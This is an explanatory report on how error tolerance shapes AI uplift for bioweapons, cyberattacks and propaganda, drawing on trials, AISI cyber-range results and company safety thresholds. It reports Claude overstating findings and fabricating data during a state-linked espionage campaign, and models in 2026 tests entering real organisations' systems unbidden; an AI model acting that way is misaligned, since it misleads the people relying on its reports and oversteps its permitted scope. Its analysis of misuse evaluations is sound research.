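Most people agree that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, but they disagree about how much a dangerous project would need and how long a beginner would take to acquire it.

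Those who consider it a strong barrier point out that instructions were available long before chatbots. They argue that if information had been the main obstacle, the internet should already have removed it. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* notes that published protocols exist for most of the relevant techniques, but that biologists see an enormous gap between having instructions and carrying them out. A commentary from the University of Cambridge adds that nobody can avoid repeated real-world testing, and that the move from design to physical work is a "significant pinch point".

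Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that no single person can possess all the relevant tacit knowledge. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know that they are doing something essential. Some exists only in a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A secret programme has particular trouble building up this knowledge, because the measures that prevent detection also make it harder for people to learn from one another.

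She adds that a biological agent has to survive several further stages, each with its own demands, before it becomes a weapon. Both the American and the Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through. Assessments that cover only the first stage, as the Active Site trial did, therefore leave out much of the process, and the later stages would remain even if a model made the first one easy for everyone.

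In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say they think this picture overstates the barrier. They rank laboratory skills from routine work to expert judgment. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual skills in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills.

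They support this with the number of people who learn such skills. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biological systems. Some teenagers have worked with gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples show that the skills are common, but most students learn them with teachers who correct their mistakes. The examples are therefore weaker evidence about someone who learns alone and in secret from an AI model.

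The Active Site trial is more relevant, and it partly supports each side. Its researchers had expected novices to find the first core task hard because it relies on skills traditionally learned from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet group completed it without a mentor or an AI model. The 39 sessions totaled 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, so Jia and colleagues seem to be right that beginners can learn at least some of these skills in weeks. The other two core tasks were much harder than expected, and some people who failed them had apparently made no mistake in their plan.

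SecureBio's scientists also claim that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of user error. This is plausible, but how much error a protocol tolerates depends on the kind of error. A procedure may survive some clumsy handling and still fail completely if a model has recommended the wrong materials. The second core task seems to have been like this, since nobody who made an unworkable choice in their last attempt succeeded.

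If the work tolerates slightly clumsy handling, a model that gets the plan right might be enough for some beginners, but a better plan helps much less if the work requires steady hands and years of judgment. People who agree about how often today's models are wrong may therefore still expect different amounts of danger from more accurate models, depending on how much tacit knowledge they think the work requires.

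RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn more broadly, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes master difficult practical work for a violent purpose. However, it involved chemistry rather than living material, and we can't infer from one known success how many people tried something similar and failed.

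In the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares lean toward the other side. They conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks, and that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. They note the opposing view, but they wrote before the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis appeared. In the Active Site trial, some of what looked like a physical barrier turned out to be a digital mistake, so the two kinds of task are harder to separate than the review suggests.

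The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis supports one half of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument and weakens the evidence for the other. Many novices followed a plan that couldn't work and didn't find the mistake in time, as her paradox predicts. But when a bad plan caused the failure, a lack of hands-on skill isn't needed to explain it. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that novices couldn't catch the models' errors than that they couldn't have done the work with correct advice.

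Researchers will probably continue to lack direct evidence about a complete attempt. According to *Bio hazards*, making the components of a biological weapon to measure how much AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Published trials use harmless materials instead, which may not require the same handling as dangerous ones. No study has tested whether AI could help someone maintain the right conditions long enough to produce a weapon at scale, the stage at which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects many attempts to fail.

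## Cyberattacks: why tolerance depends on the target

Breaking into a company's network takes a series of steps, as making a biological weapon does, but in many cyberattacks one mistake is less likely to ruin the attempt. In these attacks, the attacker can tell within seconds whether a step worked, try again with little effort, and leave a difficult network for an easier one. In some others, one mistake is just as likely to ruin the attempt.

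### Quick feedback and failures that raise the alarm

The novices in the Active Site trial waited up to a day for test results, but someone who types a wrong password finds out at once. If a program written by an AI model doesn't run, it usually stops with an error message, and the user can ask the model to fix it. Noticing and redoing errors makes a large difference over many steps. By the earlier formula, a chain of 32 steps, each 90% accurate, succeeds 3% of the time if the attacker notices no errors and 70% if they notice nine in ten.

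Attackers get worse feedback on some questions. A login attempt shows whether a password works, but not whether the files it protects are worth stealing. Intruders also can't easily tell whether anyone has noticed them.

Retrying can also be risky, because a failed try can alert defenders, who may then shut the attacker out. If the attacker notices every failure, the chance of eventually completing a step is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*), where *p* is the chance that a single try works and *c* is the chance that a failed try leads the defenders to end the attack. This is the same formula as for the clock builder who may give up after each failed clock.

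The clock builder's steps succeed at the same rate when a share *c* of the errors goes unnoticed. A failure that alerts the defenders therefore hurts the attacker as much as an error the attacker never notices. The table gives the chance of finishing 32 steps.

| Failed tries that end the attack | Model right 70% of the time | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
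| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One in ten | 26% | 70% | 97% |
| Half | 0.2% | 18% | 85% |
| All | 0.001% | 3% | 72% |

An attacker using the same model, which is right 90% of the time, can be certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on how the defenders respond. The top row overstates the attacker's chances, because a real attacker can run out of money or ideas, and a model may give the same wrong answer every time. The other rows may overstate them too, because defenders can notice even an intruder whose actions all succeed.

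### Attackers who will take any weak target

An opportunistic attacker wants money or access and doesn't much care whose, while a targeted attacker wants something that only one organisation has, such as a company's designs. Suppose that 5 networks in 100 are poorly defended, and that an attacker with an AI model can break into 80% of the poorly defended ones and 1% of the rest. An opportunistic attacker who tries all 100 can expect to break into about five, but a targeted attacker who needs one particular well-defended network has only a 1% chance of breaking in.

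Now suppose a less reliable model halves both success rates. Both attackers lose half their expected gain, but the opportunist can make up the loss by trying another hundred networks. The targeted attacker can only try the same network again, and its defenders may now be alert.

Switching targets also saves effort. A well-defended network wastes an opportunistic hacker's time, just as a replier who never pays wastes the time of Herley's scammer, so it makes sense to leave as soon as the defences look strong. But like mailing more leaflets, switching doesn't make up for an error repeated in every attempt.

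*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes an attacker who worked this way. FortiGate devices guard the boundary between an organisation's network and the internet. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 of them in more than 55 countries. AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write software, and got into devices whose owners had neglected basic precautions.

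The AI's work was often not good enough for anything harder. Its software did what the attacker needed in ordinary cases but failed in unusual ones. Its plans were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled to adapt them when a network differed from what the plan assumed. In notes, the attacker recorded repeated failures and described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". According to AWS, the attacker largely failed at everything beyond the simplest automated attacks, and moved on to less protected targets when defences were stronger.

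These errors didn't stop the attacker from compromising 600 devices in a broad campaign, but it's unclear whether the campaign made money. AWS suspects a financial motive and saw what looked like preparations for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, but it doesn't report that anyone paid. Some organisations owned several of the devices, so there were fewer than 600 victims. AWS also doesn't say how many devices the attacker tried, so the success rate is unknown.

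AWS judges that an operation of this size would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. This is an expert estimate of uplift, made without a comparison group. Criminals were automating attacks on thousands of computers long before language models existed, so a fair baseline would include the software they already had.

One of the attacker's mistakes did hurt the whole operation. The attacker left plans, software and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. AWS found the server, worked out how the campaign operated and shared the information with other defenders. Like the notes that GPT-3 left in DC Weekly's articles, this error exposed the whole operation, whereas a failed attack on one company meant losing only that target.

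Good defences protected the organisations that had them but may not have reduced the total harm much, because an attacker who gives up quickly can find another victim the same afternoon. The AI's errors would protect people in general only if weak networks became so rare that finding one cost more than attacking it earned.

### A spying campaign against about 30 chosen targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers with more skill and a much shorter list of targets. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group selected roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack several of them at once. Anthropic confirmed a handful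 of successful intrusions.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from one stage to the next. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, it worked for two to six hours, and the review took five to twenty minutes.

These reviews mattered because Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Some login details it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

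These are false reports of success, but the operators could catch them more easily than the airline customer who was promised a refund. They could test login details by using them, at some risk of attracting attention. Recognising public information takes some knowledge of the subject, or at least a search, but a professional can often do it in minutes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's paradox about users who can't judge a model's advice therefore applied much less to this group than it would to novices. Anthropic doesn't say whether any intrusion failed because of one of Claude's errors.

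Outside researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports both alarm and scepticism. Experts in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had probably understated the human role, and some suspected a marketing motive. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* adds that the attacks succeeded against only a few of dozens of targets, which fits poorly with the claim of autonomy.

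The sceptics have a good point about the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic inferred it from the number, speed and pattern of requests, so it measures the AI's share of the work, not how well the campaign would have gone without people. The operators' small share included the checks that caught false results, and an attack can depend on such checks even if they take only a few minutes. Anthropic could also see only what happened in Claude, so it could have missed work the operators did elsewhere.

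The low success rate is weaker evidence because no human team attacked the same 30 organisations without AI, so we don't know how many intrusions to expect. The targets may have had good defences. If the sceptics are right that people did more of the work, the attack relied even more on skilled people to correct the model.

| | Spying campaign | Criminal campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Anthropic | AWS |
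| Attackers | Well-resourced, state-sponsored group | Individual or small group with low to medium skill |
| Targets | About 30 that the operators chose | Any device whose owner had neglected basic precautions |
| Known result | A handful of intrusions | More than 600 devices |
| Main way of coping with errors | Checking the AI's results | Moving on to other targets |

The spies could also have benefited from switching targets. If "a handful" means five, they succeeded at about one target in six. At that rate, and if the attempts were independent, a spy agency that wanted secrets from any of the 30 targets would have had a better than 99% chance of getting some, compared with about a one-in-six chance for an agency that needed one particular company's secrets. The first agency can tolerate many more errors, even though the attack on each organisation may be identical in both cases.

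### Simulated attacks over repeated runs

Both campaigns used models that were at least nine months old by December 2026. For newer models, the best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's weakly defended network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

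AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had also completed Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial systems. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The newest results, on a harder range called Zero Energy, are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

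| Month in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
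| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A small difference in accuracy per step can separate a model that rarely finishes from one that usually does. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get through each step 93.1% of the time to finish one run in ten, 96.3% to finish three in ten and 98.4% to finish six in ten. These rates include steps that the model gets right only after correcting its own mistakes.

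In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, but it finished the whole attack in only three runs in ten. Which figure matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who needs control of the whole network gains nothing from a run that stops at step 22, but a thief may already have found something to sell by then.

Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time, because AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on The Last Ones and an industrial range, and finds that each doubling of computing power improves performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker who can pay for longer runs therefore gets more out of the same imperfect model.

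Repeated attempts are also cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the downloadable model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress. At $85 a run, a model that succeeds one time in ten costs an average of $850 per success. That may be a small expense for a criminal who can use each run on a different weak network.

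An unreliable model is less useful against a single network that can shut the attacker out. Suppose each failed run has a 50% chance of permanently ending the attacker's access, and runs are independent. However much the attacker spends, a model that succeeds in one run out of ten then has only an 18% chance of ever succeeding, compared with 75% for a model that succeeds in six out of ten.

The Last Ones also leaves out the beginning of an attack, because the model starts with access to the network. A real attacker has to get that access first, perhaps with a phishing email like the ones that 54% of recipients clicked in one of the experiments above.

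### A harder network, solved every time

AISI built Zero Energy to be much more difficult than its earlier ranges. It represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it follows many standard security practices. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in the earlier ranges, but this one had none. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months, and AISI expected the range to remain difficult for much longer than it did.

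OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. Constantin reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs are too few to rule out a true success rate of about 74%, though that rate would have been the best result on the easier range a few months earlier.

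Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own software, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its ranges before. This makes an attack more tolerant of errors, since a wrong guess takes only a little time and rules something out. The criminal in AWS's account, by contrast, couldn't work out why an attack had failed or find another way when the standard approach didn't work.

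The test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. But Thesis9 reports that AISI considers the results a lower bound on what the models can do.

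### Networks that someone is watching

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for actions that would set off alerts. The ranges therefore come closest to the top row of the earlier table, in which no failure ends the attack. AISI's results give good reason to doubt that a network's difficulty alone will stop the best models, but they don't measure how much errors hurt an intruder's chances when defenders respond.

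The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, has tested something closer to this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, including on one set of short tasks in three areas. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but barely changed in evasion (51% to 52%). If evasion in these tasks means avoiding detection, the newer model was better at breaking in but hardly any better at going unnoticed. This finding is tentative because there were only 22 tasks across the three areas.

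Irregular also ran ten long scenarios in which a model had to plan an attack and recover from failures along the way. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of them, but its average success rate was 59%. The average is more relevant to an attacker who gets only one try, while the nine out of ten matters more if a failed attack can be repeated.

The model didn't succeed against any fully hardened target in Irregular's tests, but it had a perfect record on Zero Energy, which AISI also regards as a hardened network. These results are compatible because the two organisations tested different things. Irregular's hardest challenges used real, current software and hardware, while AISI's network was a simulation in which the model began with some access. "Hardened" has no agreed threshold, so claims that AI can or can't break into hardened targets are unclear unless the targets are specified.

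The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on a defended network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos got all the way through, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen scored the models using the network's logs rather than the models' own reports, so a false report of success couldn't raise a score. The models had no supporting software, which a real attacker would probably use.

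In several tests during 2026, including one that AISI ran, models acted against real organisations and in some cases entered their systems. This was not misuse, because nobody had directed the models to harm those organisations.

Detection also has to be fast, since GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If a failed attempt sets off an alert on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, the attacker has had as much freedom over the weekend as on a network with no alerts. A large bank may have staff watching day and night, while a small firm may have nobody, so the same model could succeed at the firm despite mistakes that would get it stopped at the bank.

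### When the attacker's mistake makes the damage worse

A cyberattack may harm its victims even when an error spoils the attacker's plan. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security. He designed the worm to use so little of a computer's capacity that nobody would notice it.

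The worm was supposed to check whether a computer already had a copy. Morris worried that people would protect their computers by faking the answer, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. But he badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same computer, and copies piled up until machines around the country slowed down or crashed.

Morris and a friend then sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The court put the cost of dealing with the worm at $200 to more than $53,000 per installation.

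By the definition used here, Morris's plan didn't tolerate the error, because he wanted the worm to go unnoticed and it became front-page news. But the error caused most of the damage. In the earlier formula for a victim's expected harm, *H*₂ (the harm when an attack fails) was far larger than *H*₁ (the harm when it succeeds).

No language model was involved, but faulty software written by an AI could have the same effect. A criminal who locks a company's files for ransom needs to be able to unlock them, or victims will learn that paying is useless. If a bug destroys the files instead, the criminal may lose future income, but the company has lost its files whether or not it pays.

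## How uplift tests should account for errors

A test of uplift usually ends in a score, such as the share of questions people answered correctly or an expert's mark for a written plan. What the score implies about harm depends on how well the misuse tolerates errors. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, split the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack into three factors:

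*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. The harm AI adds is the total harm with AI minus the total harm without it.

Suppose an AI model lets spammers send twice as many emails, but garbles one in five so badly that nobody answers it. *N* doubles and *P* falls by a fifth, so total harm rises by 60%. A study that compared only the success rates of individual emails would report negative uplift.

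For a misuse that tolerates few errors, *P* may be close to zero for nearly everyone. An uplift test then has to measure whether the model raises *P* appreciably, because a score for part of the task can increase a lot while *P* barely changes.

### Volume, cost and real audiences

For propaganda, spam and mass fraud, it helps to know how many usable results an attacker gets per dollar. Suppose a choir pays a writer $5 for each short poem on its leaflets. An AI model can write a poem for 1 cent, and an assistant charges 49 cents to read each poem and discard the bad ones. If a share *u* of the poems is usable, each usable poem costs $0.50 / *u*, which is 56 cents when 90% are usable and $1 when half are. Models with those two rates would score very differently on a quality test, but either would save the choir at least $4 per usable poem. The writer is cheaper only if fewer than one in ten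 AI poems is usable.

Goldstein and Sastry list reliability, cost and ease of use among the factors that determine whether a bad actor would find an AI system worth using. They cite Musser's 2023 cost model, which estimates how a propagandist's savings change with the share of usable output and the risk of discovery. That risk matters because one bad output can expose many usable ones, as DC Weekly's leftover notes did.

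Cost per message doesn't show whether anyone responds. The persuasion experiments described earlier measured the effect on paid participants, while most of the influence operations that investigators have found reached few people. Field experiments come closer to real conditions. In one that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent 7,132 US state legislators letters from supposed constituents, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. Legislators are the people a lobbyist would want to reach, though a reply doesn't mean that a legislator's vote changed.

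Researchers can't give a propaganda agency a new model to see how the agency uses it. For phishing, Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safer test, in which researchers would add AI-written emails to the fake phishing emails that some companies already send their staff as training.

Misuses that tolerate errors also leave many real cases to count, such as fraud complaints and banned accounts. These counts are incomplete, but they can correct wrong guesses about what people will do. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US analysts in the 1980s feared public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Biological weapons attempts are too rare for this kind of correction, so evaluators have to rely more on tests.

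### Whether the whole task works

If a plan for building a clock has twenty steps and eighteen are right, a grader who marks each step separately would give it 90%, but the clock wouldn't run. Partial credit is useful for finding where people fail, but misleading when read as the chance of success.

Ratios can mislead in a similar way. If a model raises a clock builder's accuracy from 90% to 99% per step, a study of single steps would show a 1.1-fold improvement, although the chance of finishing the twenty-step clock rises almost sevenfold.

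An average success rate also doesn't show how success is spread across users. Suppose 20 people each try a task once and one succeeds. Everyone may have had a 5% chance, in which case about eight of them would succeed at least once if each tried ten times. Or one person may always be able to do it and the other 19 never, in which case more tries wouldn't increase the number who succeed. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they let the same people try more than once.

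Testers also need to know how often users notice mistakes before relying on them. One way to measure this is to ask users how sure they are of each answer and compare their confidence with whether the answer was correct.

### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured confidence as well as accuracy. The study, by SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, covered eight sets of computer-based biology problems related to biosecurity. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with AI models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did longer tasks with or without AI, usually one task each. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

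The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so more than four in five answers were still wrong, and the increase was only about 3.4-fold. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. The researchers describe the interval as one for an odds ratio, and multiplying the odds at 5% by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

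Results differed a great deal from test to test. The experts in the table had the internet but no AI.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not available |
| Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not available |

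AI helped most by ratio on the virology test, where scores rose more than fivefold, but the gain in percentage points was far larger on the programming task. The two groups had statistically similar results on the long virology problem. The researchers had given everyone the key paper for that problem, and they suspect this removed the model's main advantage, finding the right source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

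The two virology and pathogen tests gave credit only if people picked out every true statement in a list, which makes them more like an intolerant task than a quiz with part marks would be. But each question was still scored separately. If someone needed five independent answers to all be correct, then at the study's overall accuracy rates their chance of success would rise from about one in 3.2 million to one in 7,000 with AI. The uplift ratio would be around 450, but they would still almost certainly fail.

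The confidence results suggest that many errors went unnoticed. When novices with AI said they were 100% sure, they scored about 0.45 on average, where 1 is fully correct. The internet group scored about 0.35 when equally sure, so AI made people's confidence somewhat better founded, but they were still far too confident. The novices with AI were overconfident even though 83% of them had tried to verify the models' answers.

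On most of the tests with available data, the best AI model alone beat the novices who were using AI. On a molecular biology test, for example, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. The novices would often have done better by copying the best model's answers, so the study may understate what a user could get from these models. Novices with AI did beat the models alone on a general exam of very hard questions, but some people had found the exam's questions and answers online, and the researchers cut that part of the study short.

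Only ten people answered the written questions, so the study shows little about how uplift varies between novices. It also doesn't show what happens in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues used models from about the same time in their Active Site trial and found no clear gain in completed core tasks. They concluded that computer-based tests need checking against physical work.

### Higher marks for plans that would still fail

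In several studies, people have written plans for a biological attack and experts have rated them. RAND published one of the earliest in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model from the summer of 2023. The experts' ratings of the two groups' plans didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time). With so few teams, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant.

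Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes later trials with newer models, in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude 4 models with safeguards removed got much higher marks and made substantially fewer critical errors than those with only the internet. According to Gupta and colleagues, marks were 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. Each group had only eight to ten people.

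Anthropic also ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people and basic, harmless procedures, and saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI, so the model had little room to help. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem, because almost nobody finished. A test detects uplift best when a fair share of the people without AI succeed and a fair share fail.

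Plans were still badly flawed in April 2026, when Anthropic published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, reports a trial on laboratory planning in virology. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors per plan, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The model working as an agent had the highest average score in the trial, 0.68, compared with 0.27 for the control group.

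If critical errors were scattered at random among the plans (a Poisson distribution), a share e^(−*m*) of plans would have none, where *m* is the average number per plan. At an average of 6.6, about one plan in 735 would have none, and at 4.3, about one in 74. Cutting critical errors by a third would therefore make plans without them ten times as common, but nearly every plan would still contain at least one. The average would have to fall to about 0.7 for half of the plans to have none. Real errors probably cluster in the weaker plans, which would make plans without critical errors more common than calculated here.

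In a separate trial on the most severe threats, Anthropic asked people with biology PhDs to construct plans. Every plan from them or from a model working alone had critical shortcomings, but specialists consistently produced largely feasible ones. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model multiplies abilities people already have. If so, evaluators who test novices can miss most of the uplift, and they learn little about novices from testing specialists.

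The latest results come from Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its main findings on biology. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model.

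Saving three weeks of work helps someone who can repair an infeasible plan, but is of little use to someone who can't tell that the plan is infeasible. Reporting only the hours saved would have made the model look more dangerous to the public than the test showed, and reporting only feasibility would have hidden how much the model could speed up an expert.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This shows how much AI has added in total. Comparing each model with the one before it might show only small gains, even if they added up to a large one.

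### Expert instruction without a better plan

Gupta and colleagues' own study, which Amazon published in July 2026, is much larger. It had 527 participants and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most participants had taken a relevant college course, but none had completed a relevant degree. Some planned an attack with the internet alone and some with a pre-release AI model. Others wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model's help. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

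The researchers counted uplift as material only if a rating rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant, for both new and revised plans. They separately assessed whether the model's instruction matched that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. For a further criterion, reliability, they used the experts' estimates of how likely the plans were to succeed.

| Weapon type | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of success | Chance required to count as reliable | Material uplift |
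|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

All four types passed the test for expert instruction, which required only 10% of the plans to reach that level. Passing this test reveals little about the outcome. Experts rated the instruction almost equally highly in the chemical and radiological plans, but only the radiological plans met the bar for material uplift. Someone who tested only how well the model taught would have been equally alarmed by both.

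The reliability criterion assesses the whole plan, which is appropriate for a misuse that doesn't tolerate errors, but its thresholds for the chance of success are odd. The researchers based each threshold on how often known past plots of that type had got that far. Past radiological plots rarely did, so a radiological plan needs only a 7% chance, while a chemical plan needs 55%. A chemical plan with a 50% chance of success would therefore fail the criterion, although it would be far more alarming than a radiological plan with a 7% chance. The criterion also required an estimate of mass casualties, and only the radiological plans met both parts.

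The rule requiring an increase of a tenth of the scale has a similar gap. A model that raised the estimated chance of success from 1% to 8% would multiply it by eight but still fall short of the required 10 points. A company worried about rare disasters would probably want to know about such an increase.

The estimates are uncertain. Technical experts put the biological plans' average chance of success at 7%, while experts on terrorist and criminal operations put it at 25%. The table gives the lower figure. An average of 7% could also come from a few good plans among many hopeless ones.

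Nobody carried out the plans, which Gupta and colleagues regard as an unavoidable limit of such research, since executing an attack plan to test it would be unethical. Experts' estimates can be far off, as their forecasts for the Active Site trial were. After the study, Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest.

### What company thresholds require

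Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and commit them to stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. Gupta and colleagues compared the wording of frameworks from Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They found that only Amazon's threshold for weapons of mass destruction explicitly requires the model's help to be reliable, using the phrase "reliably produce and deploy". Meta's framework mentions reliability only for cyberattacks. Some of the versions they compared date from 2023 and 2024, but Anthropic's wording in 2026 still has no such requirement.

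A model passes Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. The higher threshold covers help for expert-backed teams with weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic concedes that many models already give such teams significant help in the literal sense, because they make the teams more productive in general, and says it will probably revise the wording. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the company treats several of its models as having passed the lower threshold.

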